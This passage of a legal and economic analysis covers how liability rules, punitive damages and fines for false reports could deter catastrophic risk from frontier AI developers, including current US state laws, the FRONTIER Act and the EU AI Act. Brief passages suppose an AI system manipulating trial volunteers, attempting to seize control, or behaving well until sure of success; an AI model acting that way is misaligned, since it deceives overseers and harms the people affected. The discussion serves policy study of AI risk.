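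This second subsidy worsens excessive activity among firms that could otherwise pay. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer bears $9 billion of the $19 billion that its project costs society, so it will go ahead if the project brings it $12 billion, even though the project isn't worth the risk.

The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts treat causation. Suppose a careless firm pays only for disasters that proper care would have prevented. If the developer spends $1 billion on care, a fifth of the disasters it might cause would have happened even with $9 billion of care, so it no longer pays for those. A developer that falls just short of the standard then pays for almost none of the disasters it causes, so it loses the sharp incentive to meet the standard. In the example, full care would again require assets of $5,000 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that negligence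 with this kind of causation test can leave society worse off than strict liability.

### How a duty to report compares

A duty to report truthfully gives a similarly sharp incentive, because a developer that tells the truth owes no fine, however much of its research it has automated and however bad any later disaster is. The fine can therefore deter misreporting even if it is much smaller than the harm.

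Unlike damages for negligence, the fine requires neither a disaster nor proof that the lie caused one. Suppose that a true report would lead the regulator to order the full $9 billion of care, and that the developer is strictly liable for any disaster. If the developer with $200 billion tells the truth, it spends $9 billion on care and expects to lose $0.4 billion in damages. If it lies, it spends $1 billion on care and expects to lose $2 billion in damages, so lying saves it $6.4 billion. If a fine could take everything the developer owns, a detection chance of a little over 3% would be enough to make it tell the truth and take full care, whereas liability for the disaster gets it to spend only $1 billion on care.

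But a true report improves safety only if someone acts on it. The example assumes that the regulator knows the right level of care and has the power to order it. If the regulator only collected reports, the developer would report honestly but still spend $1 billion.

A firm can also estimate the cost of meeting a standard of care more easily than the cost of reporting its research honestly, which depends on what the regulator does next. If the regulator orders a pause that costs the developer $60 billion, the chance of detection needed to deter misreporting rises from about 3% to 30%. False reports may also attract no attention, whereas a disaster would attract investigators by itself.

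### Spending on care and limiting the damage

Shavell treats care as effort, such as staying alert, that doesn't use up a firm's money. A firm that pays for care in cash has less left for victims to collect. Beard showed in 1990 that this makes care cheaper for the firm, and Miceli and Segerson (2002) derive the same result from a simpler model in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. If there is a 30% chance of a ruinous accident, a dollar spent on care costs the firm only 70 cents on average, because it had a 30% chance of losing that dollar anyway. A firm that can pay for almost all of the harm may even spend more on care than is best for society.

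This effect hardly matters for rare catastrophes. At a 1% chance of disaster, the discount is one cent per dollar. The developer with $200 billion would raise its spending on care from $1 billion to about $1.005 billion.

It matters a lot whether care prevents accidents or limits the damage they do. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that when care only limits the damage, a firm takes either full care or none. Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 1%, and a $1 billion containment plan would cut the harm from $5,000 billion to $100 billion. A developer with $300 billion in assets adopts the plan, because its expected cost falls from $3 billion to $2 billion. A developer with $150 billion does not, because its expected cost is $1.5 billion without the plan and $2 billion with it.

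A firm that expects to go bankrupt in any serious accident has no financial reason to make the accident less serious. Neither developer would pay even $100 million for a plan that cut the harm to $1,000 billion. The plan would save society an expected $40 billion, but it would save the developers nothing because the accident would still bankrupt them both.

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes may still spend heavily on prevention. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a ship, where navigation equipment makes a wreck less likely and lifeboats save people after one. An owner who could not pay for the deaths in a wreck may not buy lifeboats. A wreck would then cost him more than it would have with lifeboats, so he may buy more navigation equipment than is best for society. A developer could likewise spend a lot on testing a model before release and nothing on being able to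 stop it quickly afterwards.

### Asking for less care

If a firm ignores a strict standard because it has too little to lose, a lower standard may make it more careful. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) shows that the best standard for such a firm is the highest one it would still choose to meet. The developer with $200 billion ignores a standard of $9 billion and spends $1 billion. If the courts set the standard at $3 billion, obeying would cost it no more than disobeying. If it obeyed, the chance of disaster would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

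The results for developers of different wealth are as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Collectable assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence, standard of 9 | Care under the best standard for that firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 800 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,250 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Setting a separate standard for each firm requires the court to know what each firm owns, and it gives firms a reason to look poor. A single standard for the whole industry avoids both problems. If that standard is set at $3 billion, every developer with at least $200 billion complies, but the richest ones no longer have a reason to spend $9 billion. Ganuza and Gomez conclude that the best general standard depends on how wealth is distributed, and that under certain conditions it should rise as firms get richer.

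They add that the same reasoning could apply to safety standards that a regulator enforces with fines after the event. A regulator with limited power to fine might therefore get more safety from a modest standard than from an ambitious one, but only if it has no other way to enforce the ambitious one.

### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Under all of these rules, the developer pays at most $200 billion for a $5,000 billion disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. These damages would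 charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When the system has trouble finding volunteers, it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The fault happened to come to light by hurting a limited number of people, but those who deployed the system could not have been sure that the harm would be limited. The court would order compensation for the patients and a further payment for the risk of greater harm.

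Suppose an accident does $1 billion of damage, and there was a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe instead. The expected loss from the catastrophe was $5 billion, so the developer would pay $6 billion for the damage and the risk combined. It could afford this, but it could not have paid for the catastrophe.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages S in a particular case are

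S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, based on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the system could be expected to cause. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries.

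The $5 billion in the example is N. A single accident bears all of it only if C<sub>T</sub> is also $1 billion. If the system were expected to cause $2 billion of compensable harm, the same accident would bear half, or $2.5 billion. An injury that had little to do with the catastrophic risk would bear even less.

Weil defines C<sub>T</sub> as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually caused, which can be very different. Suppose the $1 billion accident had only a 10% chance of happening, so the expected compensable harm was $100 million. The formula then gives punitive damages of $50 billion, and a developer with a 10% chance of paying them expects to pay $5 billion, as it should. If the court used the actual $1 billion instead, the damages would be $5 billion and the developer would have expected to pay only $500 million.

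Dari Mattiacci and de Geest studied punitive damages in a simpler setting, where the size of an accident is random and care affects only how often accidents happen. They found that extra damages for small accidents can fully correct a firm's incentives only if the firm could pay for the average accident. With one $5,000 billion accident for every 999 that cost $1 billion, the average is about $6 billion, which a developer with $200 billion could easily pay. But they found that punitive damages backfire when care limits the size of an accident, because they reduce the firm's gain from keeping the accident small.

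Weil wants to combine punitive damages with strict liability, although Shavell's model, which assumes that courts know the right level of care, favours negligence for firms with limited assets. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil objects that under negligence a plaintiff would have to name a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, when nobody yet knows how to build safe systems. He adds that negligence cases rarely consider whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. For example, a court considers whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Strict liability leaves these judgments to the developer, which knows more about its systems than a court does.

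### If no small accident comes first

Weil's proposal depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that with 1,000 of these warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten, only ten times that sum. A developer with $200 billion can lose at most $200 billion in any one accident, so punitive damages could cover a $5 trillion catastrophe only if there were roughly 25 warning accidents for each one.

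He replies that if the law is already in force, developers who expect such accidents will take precautions to avoid paying damages, even if no accident ever happens. He thinks these accidents are plausible even with very capable systems. An AI system might try to seize control and fail, or it might pursue only a narrow goal and have no reason to avoid being caught once it had achieved it.

This answers the worry that warning accidents will be few, but developers may still think them unlikely. A system that behaved well until it was sure of success would give no warning, and a developer worried only about this kind of failure would not expect to pay punitive damages. Weil concedes this and suggests that governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do drugs, if warning accidents prove unlikely.

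A developer might also train its model to avoid the minor harms that serve as warnings and lead to lawsuits, but leave the underlying fault and the risk of catastrophe in place. Weil's formula is designed to make this unprofitable. If the developer halves the compensable harm but not the catastrophic risk, each remaining dollar of harm carries twice the punitive damages, so the expected total stays the same. The developer can lower the total only by lowering N.

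However, a developer that eliminated compensable accidents altogether would pay no punitive damages, no matter how large the remaining risk, even though reducing small accidents by 90% would earn it no credit under the formula. Weil told Filan that he worries about this.

### Disputed probabilities and reluctant courts

A court would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was when none had happened. In the example, an expert who thought the chance was one in a million would add $5 million to the damages, and one who thought it was one in ten would add $500 billion. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other trials. The jury would have to decide only how dangerous a reasonable developer should have thought this system was when deploying it, not how dangerous AI is in general. He argues that juries do not need to be precise as long as they do not err systematically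 in one direction. He also points out that detailed safety rules require even more knowledge, since a regulator has to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it.

The argument about juries is weaker when a developer cannot pay the highest awards, because its limited assets reduce what it pays when juries award too much but not when they award too little. Suppose the correct award is $150 billion, and half of all juries would say $30 billion and the other half $270 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $200 billion can pay only that much of the larger award, so it expects to pay $115 billion.

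A developer that does not believe in catastrophic risk may also fail to anticipate the damages. Weil would therefore require liability insurance too, so that a more cautious insurer has to assess the risk before covering it.

American law is a further obstacle because the Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, it struck down an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. According to a paper published by the Federalist Society, the Court declined to set a fixed limit but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be acceptable. Punitive damages of $5 billion for a $1 billion accident are within that range. But if the same risk came to light through a $10 million accident, a $5 billion award would have a ratio of 500 to 1. The limit is therefore most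 restrictive when a very dangerous system has, by luck, done little damage.

US courts also generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer that followed normal industry practice would probably have shown neither. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this requirement fits poorly with the main reason for punitive damages, which is that ordinary compensation deters too little. That reason also applies to a careful company if its activity could cause more harm than it could pay for.

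Valuing the catastrophe is another problem, because in almost every US state damages for a death do not include what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Taken literally, this rule would make the damages for a quick and painless human extinction zero, since there would be no medical bills, suffering or bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, which would make the $5,000 billion catastrophe equivalent to 500,000 deaths.

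Weil told Filan not to expect the courts to adopt his proposal for punitive damages, noting that they had not followed similar advice from Polinsky and Shavell. He has more hope for legislation. A state could abolish the malice requirement by statute, which might also satisfy some of the Supreme Court's due process concerns by warning developers of what they might owe. He admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue and usually limit liability instead. But he thinks AI might be an exception if lawmakers were already considering a ban or a pause, since making developers pay for the harm they cause is a milder demand. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by him on strict liability, insurance requirements and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

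## Penalty ceilings in current and proposed law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that lets the state fine frontier developers for false statements about catastrophic risk. The European Union can fine them for misleading its regulators, and a bill in the US Congress would add federal fines. For a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine for a single violation ranges from $1 million in California to $1.95 billion in the EU.

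### Reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. The first was the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in amended form in January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), and it also takes effect in January 2027.

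The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Developers use their models internally for AI research, so this summary is the closest thing in the state laws to a report on AI research automation.

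None of the three laws requires developers to report how much of their research is automated. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A developer that had automated 90% of its research, and judged that this created no such risk, would not have to report the percentage.

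All three laws prohibit false statements about a company's compliance with its framework, and this can still cover some statements about automation. If the framework includes a threshold for the speed of AI progress, as Anthropic's safety policy does, a false statement about whether the company has crossed it is arguably a false statement about compliance.

New York could go further without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to consider additional reporting requirements to help safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require automation figures on a scale it defines.

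### False statements under the state laws

All three laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The prohibition also covers the confidential summaries, because it isn't limited to published documents. The laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

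The exception covers only statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a developer sincerely tells the state that people review all the code its models write, but it has never checked, and its own logs show that they review a tenth of it. The statement was honest but probably not reasonable, so the state could fine the company without proving that anyone lied. This should raise the chance of proving a violation. The exception also protects a careful company that makes a mistake, though such a company might still worry about what a court would consider reasonable.

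California's largest fine is $1 million per violation, under the penalty clause reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same limits for Illinois. The ceiling is the same whether a developer sends a false summary or none. The fines apply only to large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers.

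Earlier versions of both laws set maximum fines ten times as high. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's RAISE Act maximums fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

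Illinois does more than the other two states to raise the chance of detecting misreporting. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers compliance with the section that requires the quarterly summaries and bans false statements. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

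### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House, in a text dated July 22, 2026. The bill would require large frontier developers to send the Department of Commerce, normally every three months, a confidential summary of an assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Like the state laws, it would require reporting on risk but not on the share of research that AI does.

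The bill would also prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and in good faith. This ban would apply only to the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new model, not to the confidential quarterly summaries.

The government might still be able to fine a developer for a false summary. The bill sets a penalty for any violation of its reporting section, and a document that misdescribes the developer's assessment is arguably not the summary the section requires. This argument is weaker if the developer falsifies the assessment itself and then summarises it accurately. A separate federal statute, section 1001 of title 18, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. The statute would cover the confidential summaries,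 but prosecutors would have to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

The bill adds a second way to fine the biggest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures. The organisation would report at least every six months, and its work would cover internal use. After each assessment, the developer would send the department its own report. The government could fine the developer for any material misrepresentation or omission in that report, without having to prove that the developer knew of it.

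The department could also issue regulations requiring these reports to include more information. If it required automation figures, a false figure would fall under the clause on misrepresentation. This would be neater than extending the quarterly summaries, because the verification organisation could check the figure against the developer's unredacted records.

The maximum penalty in both parts of the bill is $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasts a year could therefore cost $365 million. The maximum for disobeying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model is $10 million per violation per day.

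The federal bill would also override parts of the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If courts read this as removing the states' false-statement clauses, developers would face larger fines for false transparency reports, but no clause would expressly ban false statements in the confidential summaries on internal use. Congress could close this gap by extending the bill's ban on false statements to every document the bill requires.

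### The EU's percentage of revenue

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request from the Commission. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so the Commission can fine it without proving that it lied. The act sets a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for misleading national authorities.

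Under the act, developers do not have to report how much of their research is done by AI systems unless the Commission asks. The Commission may request any information it needs to check a provider's compliance, and providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. It could therefore request this figure if it can show that the figure bears on those risks.

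### How large a gain each ceiling could deter

The table shows the largest gain from misreporting that each ceiling could deter for a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue. Each figure is the ceiling multiplied by a 20% chance of detection. That chance is generous, since it was only 12% in the earlier example even with every report audited.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue | Largest gain it could deter |
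|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.0015% | $200,000 |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.0015% | $200,000 |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.0046% | $600,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a day | $1 million | 0.0015% | $200,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.56% | $73 million |
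| EU AI Act | $1.95 billion | 3% | $390 million |

None of these fines could deter a lie worth $3 billion, even if the regulator caught every lie. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $15 billion, or 23% of the developer's annual revenue. At that detection rate, New York's original limits of $10 million and $30 million could have deterred gains of only $2 million and $6 million.

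The EU's ceiling depends on a company's turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind current revenue. If a developer now earning $65 billion a year had earned $10 billion in that earlier year, the largest fine would be $300 million, which could deter misreporting only for gains of up to $60 million. Frontier developers can grow fast enough for this lag to matter. Conversely, a company whose revenue has collapsed may still owe a fine based on a better year.

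These fines may still deter false statements that gain a developer very little, such as a careless exaggeration in a transparency report, because even a small fine and the embarrassment of a public case may outweigh the gain.

### Counting violations by the day

Counting each day as a separate violation is the simplest way to raise a fixed ceiling, but it works only if the false statement is a continuing violation. A misleading report on a company's website probably is one until the company corrects it. It is less clear whether a false document that a developer sends to the government once would qualify. A court might decide that the violation ended the day the developer sent it, which would bring the ceiling back down to $1 million. The statute could avoid this by requiring developers to correct false reports and fining them for each day they fail to do so.

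Even when fines accrue daily, the gain from a lie may grow along with the fine. At a 20% detection chance, a fine of $1 million a day can deter a gain of up to $200,000 a day. A developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day, so a lie that adds more than about 0.1% to its revenue is profitable no matter how long it lasts. Daily fines work better when the gain comes all at once, but to deter a $3 billion gain, the violation would still have to last 15,000 days, or about 41 years. The US government generally has only five years to sue for a civil penalty, which limits the fine for a single continuing violation to about $1.8 billion.

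The ceiling also depends on what counts as one violation. The FRONTIER Act counts days separately but doesn't specify how to count false statements within a report. If a transparency report contains ten false statements and a court treats each as a violation, a year of daily fines comes to $3.65 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, this could deter a gain of $730 million, almost twice as much as the EU's ceiling. In New York, four false quarterly summaries could bring fines of $10 million if each is a separate violation and the higher limit applies after the first.

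### Penalties based on the gain

Other laws tie the maximum to what the offender gained. If a US court convicts a company of making a false statement to a federal agency, the fine can be up to twice the company's gain or twice the loss it caused to others, unless calculating this would unduly complicate the case. This maximum rises with the gain, but a fine of twice the gain deters the lie only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. Prosecutors would also need to estimate the gain, which is difficult if the gain is a lead over rivals. If the lie caused a disaster, twice the loss could far exceed what the company could pay.

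Securities law can have a similar effect once a developer sells shares to the public. It prohibits materially misleading statements to investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can seek a civil penalty as large as the gain from a violation, plus repayment of the gain itself. Investors who lost money may also sue. Suppose a developer publishes a falsely low automation figure, and investors conclude that no regulator will order a pause. The developer then sells shares for $60 billion that would have sold for $57 billion if investors had known the truth. The penalty and repayment on its $3 billion gain could total $6 billion.

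But securities law protects investors, not the people an AI system might harm. A false statement in a confidential report does not mislead investors who never see it, though the company may mislead them if it then tells them it complies with the law. The gain must also come from deceiving investors, so avoiding a pause would not count in itself. Being listed therefore raises the cost of publishing a false figure much more than the cost of sending one to the regulator in confidence.

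### The constitutional limit on fines

A US legislature that wanted a ceiling high enough to deter a $3 billion lie would have to consider the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The Supreme Court ruled that forfeiting all of it, as the government wanted, would be grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence, partly because his failure to report had deprived the government only of information. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Court held that the ban also binds the states.

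A developer fined for a false report would probably rely on *Bajakajian*, arguing that, like the defendant in that case, it had only withheld information. The regulator could answer that it needed the information to prevent a catastrophe, whereas the unreported cash would have endangered nobody. Courts also give weight to a legislature's view of how serious an offence is, which could help a developer as long as the states cap the penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk at $1 million or $3 million.

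The constitutional test fits poorly with deterrence because a lower chance of detection requires a larger fine but does not make the offence any graver. A regulator would find a large fine easier to defend if it first raised the chance of detection. Raising that chance from 20% to 60% would reduce the fine needed to deter a lie that gains a firm $3 billion from $15 billion to $5 billion, less than twice the gain.

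The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled whether companies can invoke the Excessive Fines Clause. The Colorado Supreme Court held in 2019 that they can, in a case about the hotel company Dami Hospitality. The company had gone without compulsory insurance for its workers and owed daily fines totaling more than $800,000. The court held that judges should consider whether each day's fine is excessive, not whether the total is. If other courts take the same view, a large total made up of daily fines would be easier to defend, since $1 million a day is unlikely to seem excessive for a company that earns $178 million a day.

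The fines in current state law are far below this constitutional limit. For now, the statutes themselves keep fines too low to deter a developer with much to gain from lying, and a legislature could raise them substantially before reaching the limit.

### SB 3444 and liability for mass harm

A legislature can also limit what developers pay after a disaster. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would have protected a developer from liability if its model caused or materially enabled 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct that the model engaged in without meaningful human intervention and that would be a crime if a person did it.

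To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model. It could meet the publication requirements in other ways, such as agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models, or giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

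The argument for such a shield is that it gives companies a reason to publish their safety practices and a predictable limit on what they might owe for someone else's misuse of a model. It would also keep a developer that had followed its own rules from going bankrupt over an unexpected accident. One objection is that the developer writes the protocol, whereas under a negligence rule a court decides how much care is enough. A developer could therefore promise very little under SB 3444, keep its promise and owe nothing, unless a court found that it had been reckless.

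In the earlier example, strict liability led a developer with $200 billion in collectable assets to spend $1 billion on care. If the shield removes all of the developer's liability and its protocol requires no further spending, the developer has no financial reason to spend anything on care. Without that $1 billion, the chance of a $5,000 billion disaster doubles from 1% to 2%, which adds $50 billion to the expected harm.

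The bill might nevertheless have made false reports more costly than the state laws do. It sets no fine, and its only express ban on false statements covers a certificate about an agreement with a federal agency. But a court might hold that a false transparency report does not meet the bill's requirements, and the developer would then lose the shield. If the chance of disaster is 2% and victims would then have a 20% chance of proving the report false, lying would cost the developer in the example an expected $800 million. This is far more than any fine under the three state laws, but the developer would pay only after a disaster, and most of the victims' losses would remain uncompensated.

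By contrast, under the engrossed text of SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, the new duties do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law. Victims therefore keep any claims they already had, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the act gives them no new right to sue.

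## What a frontier developer could pay, and what it can put out of reach

Current laws cap fines for misreporting far below what the largest developers could pay. If legislatures raised those caps enough, a developer's collectable assets would become the limit on fines. Those assets usually already limit damages after a disaster, since most courts can award more than any company owns.

### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

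Outsiders know more about Anthropic's finances than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), the company held $131.7 billion of its $147.4 billion in total assets as cash and short-term investments on June 30. It had little debt, which The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) puts at $6.2 billion, all in notes to Amazon that can convert into shares.

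The November offering raised another $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. A small part of this went to the founders, who sold more than 23 million of their own shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic also placed $26 billion of shares privately with companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) estimates that this left it with about $230 billion in cash. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* gives a lower figure for cash before the offering, $96 billion, which would imply a little over $200 billion afterwards.

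Anthropic therefore resembles the developer with $200 billion in the earlier examples, and it could easily pay a fine large enough to deter many lies. At a 20% chance of detection, deterring a lie worth $3 billion requires a $15 billion fine, less than a tenth of Anthropic's $230 billion in cash. If the law allowed the regulator to take all of that cash, a 1.3% chance of detection would be enough to deter the same lie. Anthropic has already paid a bill larger than most fines in current law. Its 2025 accounts include $1.5 billion for settling a copyright lawsuit by authors, about a third of that year's revenue.

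However, the company has already promised to spend far more than it holds. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, and a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments. Nearly $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), while revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If a regulator takes two years to prove that the company lied, the company may have much less cash to pay a fine than it had when it lied.

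If the company fails, suppliers' claims under these commitments also compete with victims' claims. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* notes that Anthropic must pay for most of its computing contracts regardless of how much it uses. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $200 billion left, owes victims $1,000 billion and owes suppliers $400 billion for broken contracts. If none of these creditors has priority, each receives a seventh of its claim, so the victims get about $143 billion and the suppliers about $57 billion.

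A regulator would do worse than either group, because fines and punitive damages generally rank behind ordinary debts when a US company goes into liquidation. The regulator would collect nothing until the victims and suppliers had been paid in full. This hardly weakens deterrence, since the owners lose everything whoever gets the money. But a fine on a failing company may bring in no revenue, and punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes may never reach the people who won them.

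### How much harm these sums would cover

Anthropic could pay for two hundred incidents costing $1 billion each, the threshold in the state laws on frontier AI. It could pay for one disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, but not two. The US National Hurricane Center estimates that Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005.

Deaths cost far more by the measure US agencies use to judge safety rules, the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people would together pay for many small reductions in risk that add up to one life saved. The US Department of Transportation set it at $13.7 million for 2024, so a million deaths would be a loss of $13.7 trillion. Courts do not award this sum, but it measures the harm that a developer ought to take into account.

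Alphabet and Meta have other profitable businesses to draw on. At the end of 2024, Alphabet had shareholders' equity (assets minus debts) of about $325 billion, and it earned $100 billion that year. Meta had equity of about $183 billion and earned $62 billion. Both companies' finances have changed since then. Meta, for example, was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares in late 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

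OpenAI is still private, so its valuation is based on the price investors agreed to pay in its latest funding round. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) takes the $1.25 trillion figure from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

| Resource | Amount | Disasters like Katrina it would cover | Share of the loss from a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
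| Meta's equity, end of 2024 | $183 billion | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's cash after its offering | $230 billion | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| Alphabet's equity, end of 2024 | $325 billion | 2.6 | 2.4% |
| OpenAI's valuation, November 2026 | $1,250 billion | 10 | 9.1% |
| Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading | $1,300 billion | 10.4 | 9.5% |

Whether these companies are judgment-proof therefore depends on the size of the harm. All of them could pay for a $1 billion accident, but none could pay for a million deaths, even if a court could take its entire market value. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls being judgment-proof the standard example of a distortion in a firm's incentive to take care. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, finds several distortions in the frontier AI industry, especially in how it manages catastrophic risks, including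 a race for market share and overconfidence among founders. Even a developer that could pay for any harm might therefore take too little care.

### Why a regulator cannot collect market value

A company's market value depends on the profits that investors expect. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the adjusted figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Investors who value such a company at $1.25 trillion are paying mostly for future profits, which a court cannot seize.

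Market value can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $81.91 three trading days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The fall of about 16% erased some $200 billion of market value, nearly as much as all the company's cash, although nobody had fined the company or accused it of anything new.

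A company can sometimes pay far more than the cash it holds, because it can turn some of its expected profits into cash by borrowing or selling new shares. BP had about $8 billion in cash before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and eventually paid more than $65 billion for it. It suspended its dividend, sold oil fields and spread much of the cost over many years.

BP could do this because most of its oil business survived the spill. Alphabet might likewise pay for an AI disaster out of its advertising profits. Anthropic has no second business to fall back on, and NDTV Profit reports that this concerns bond investors. If one of its models caused a disaster and the government suspended that model, Anthropic would lose much of its income just when it needed to raise money.

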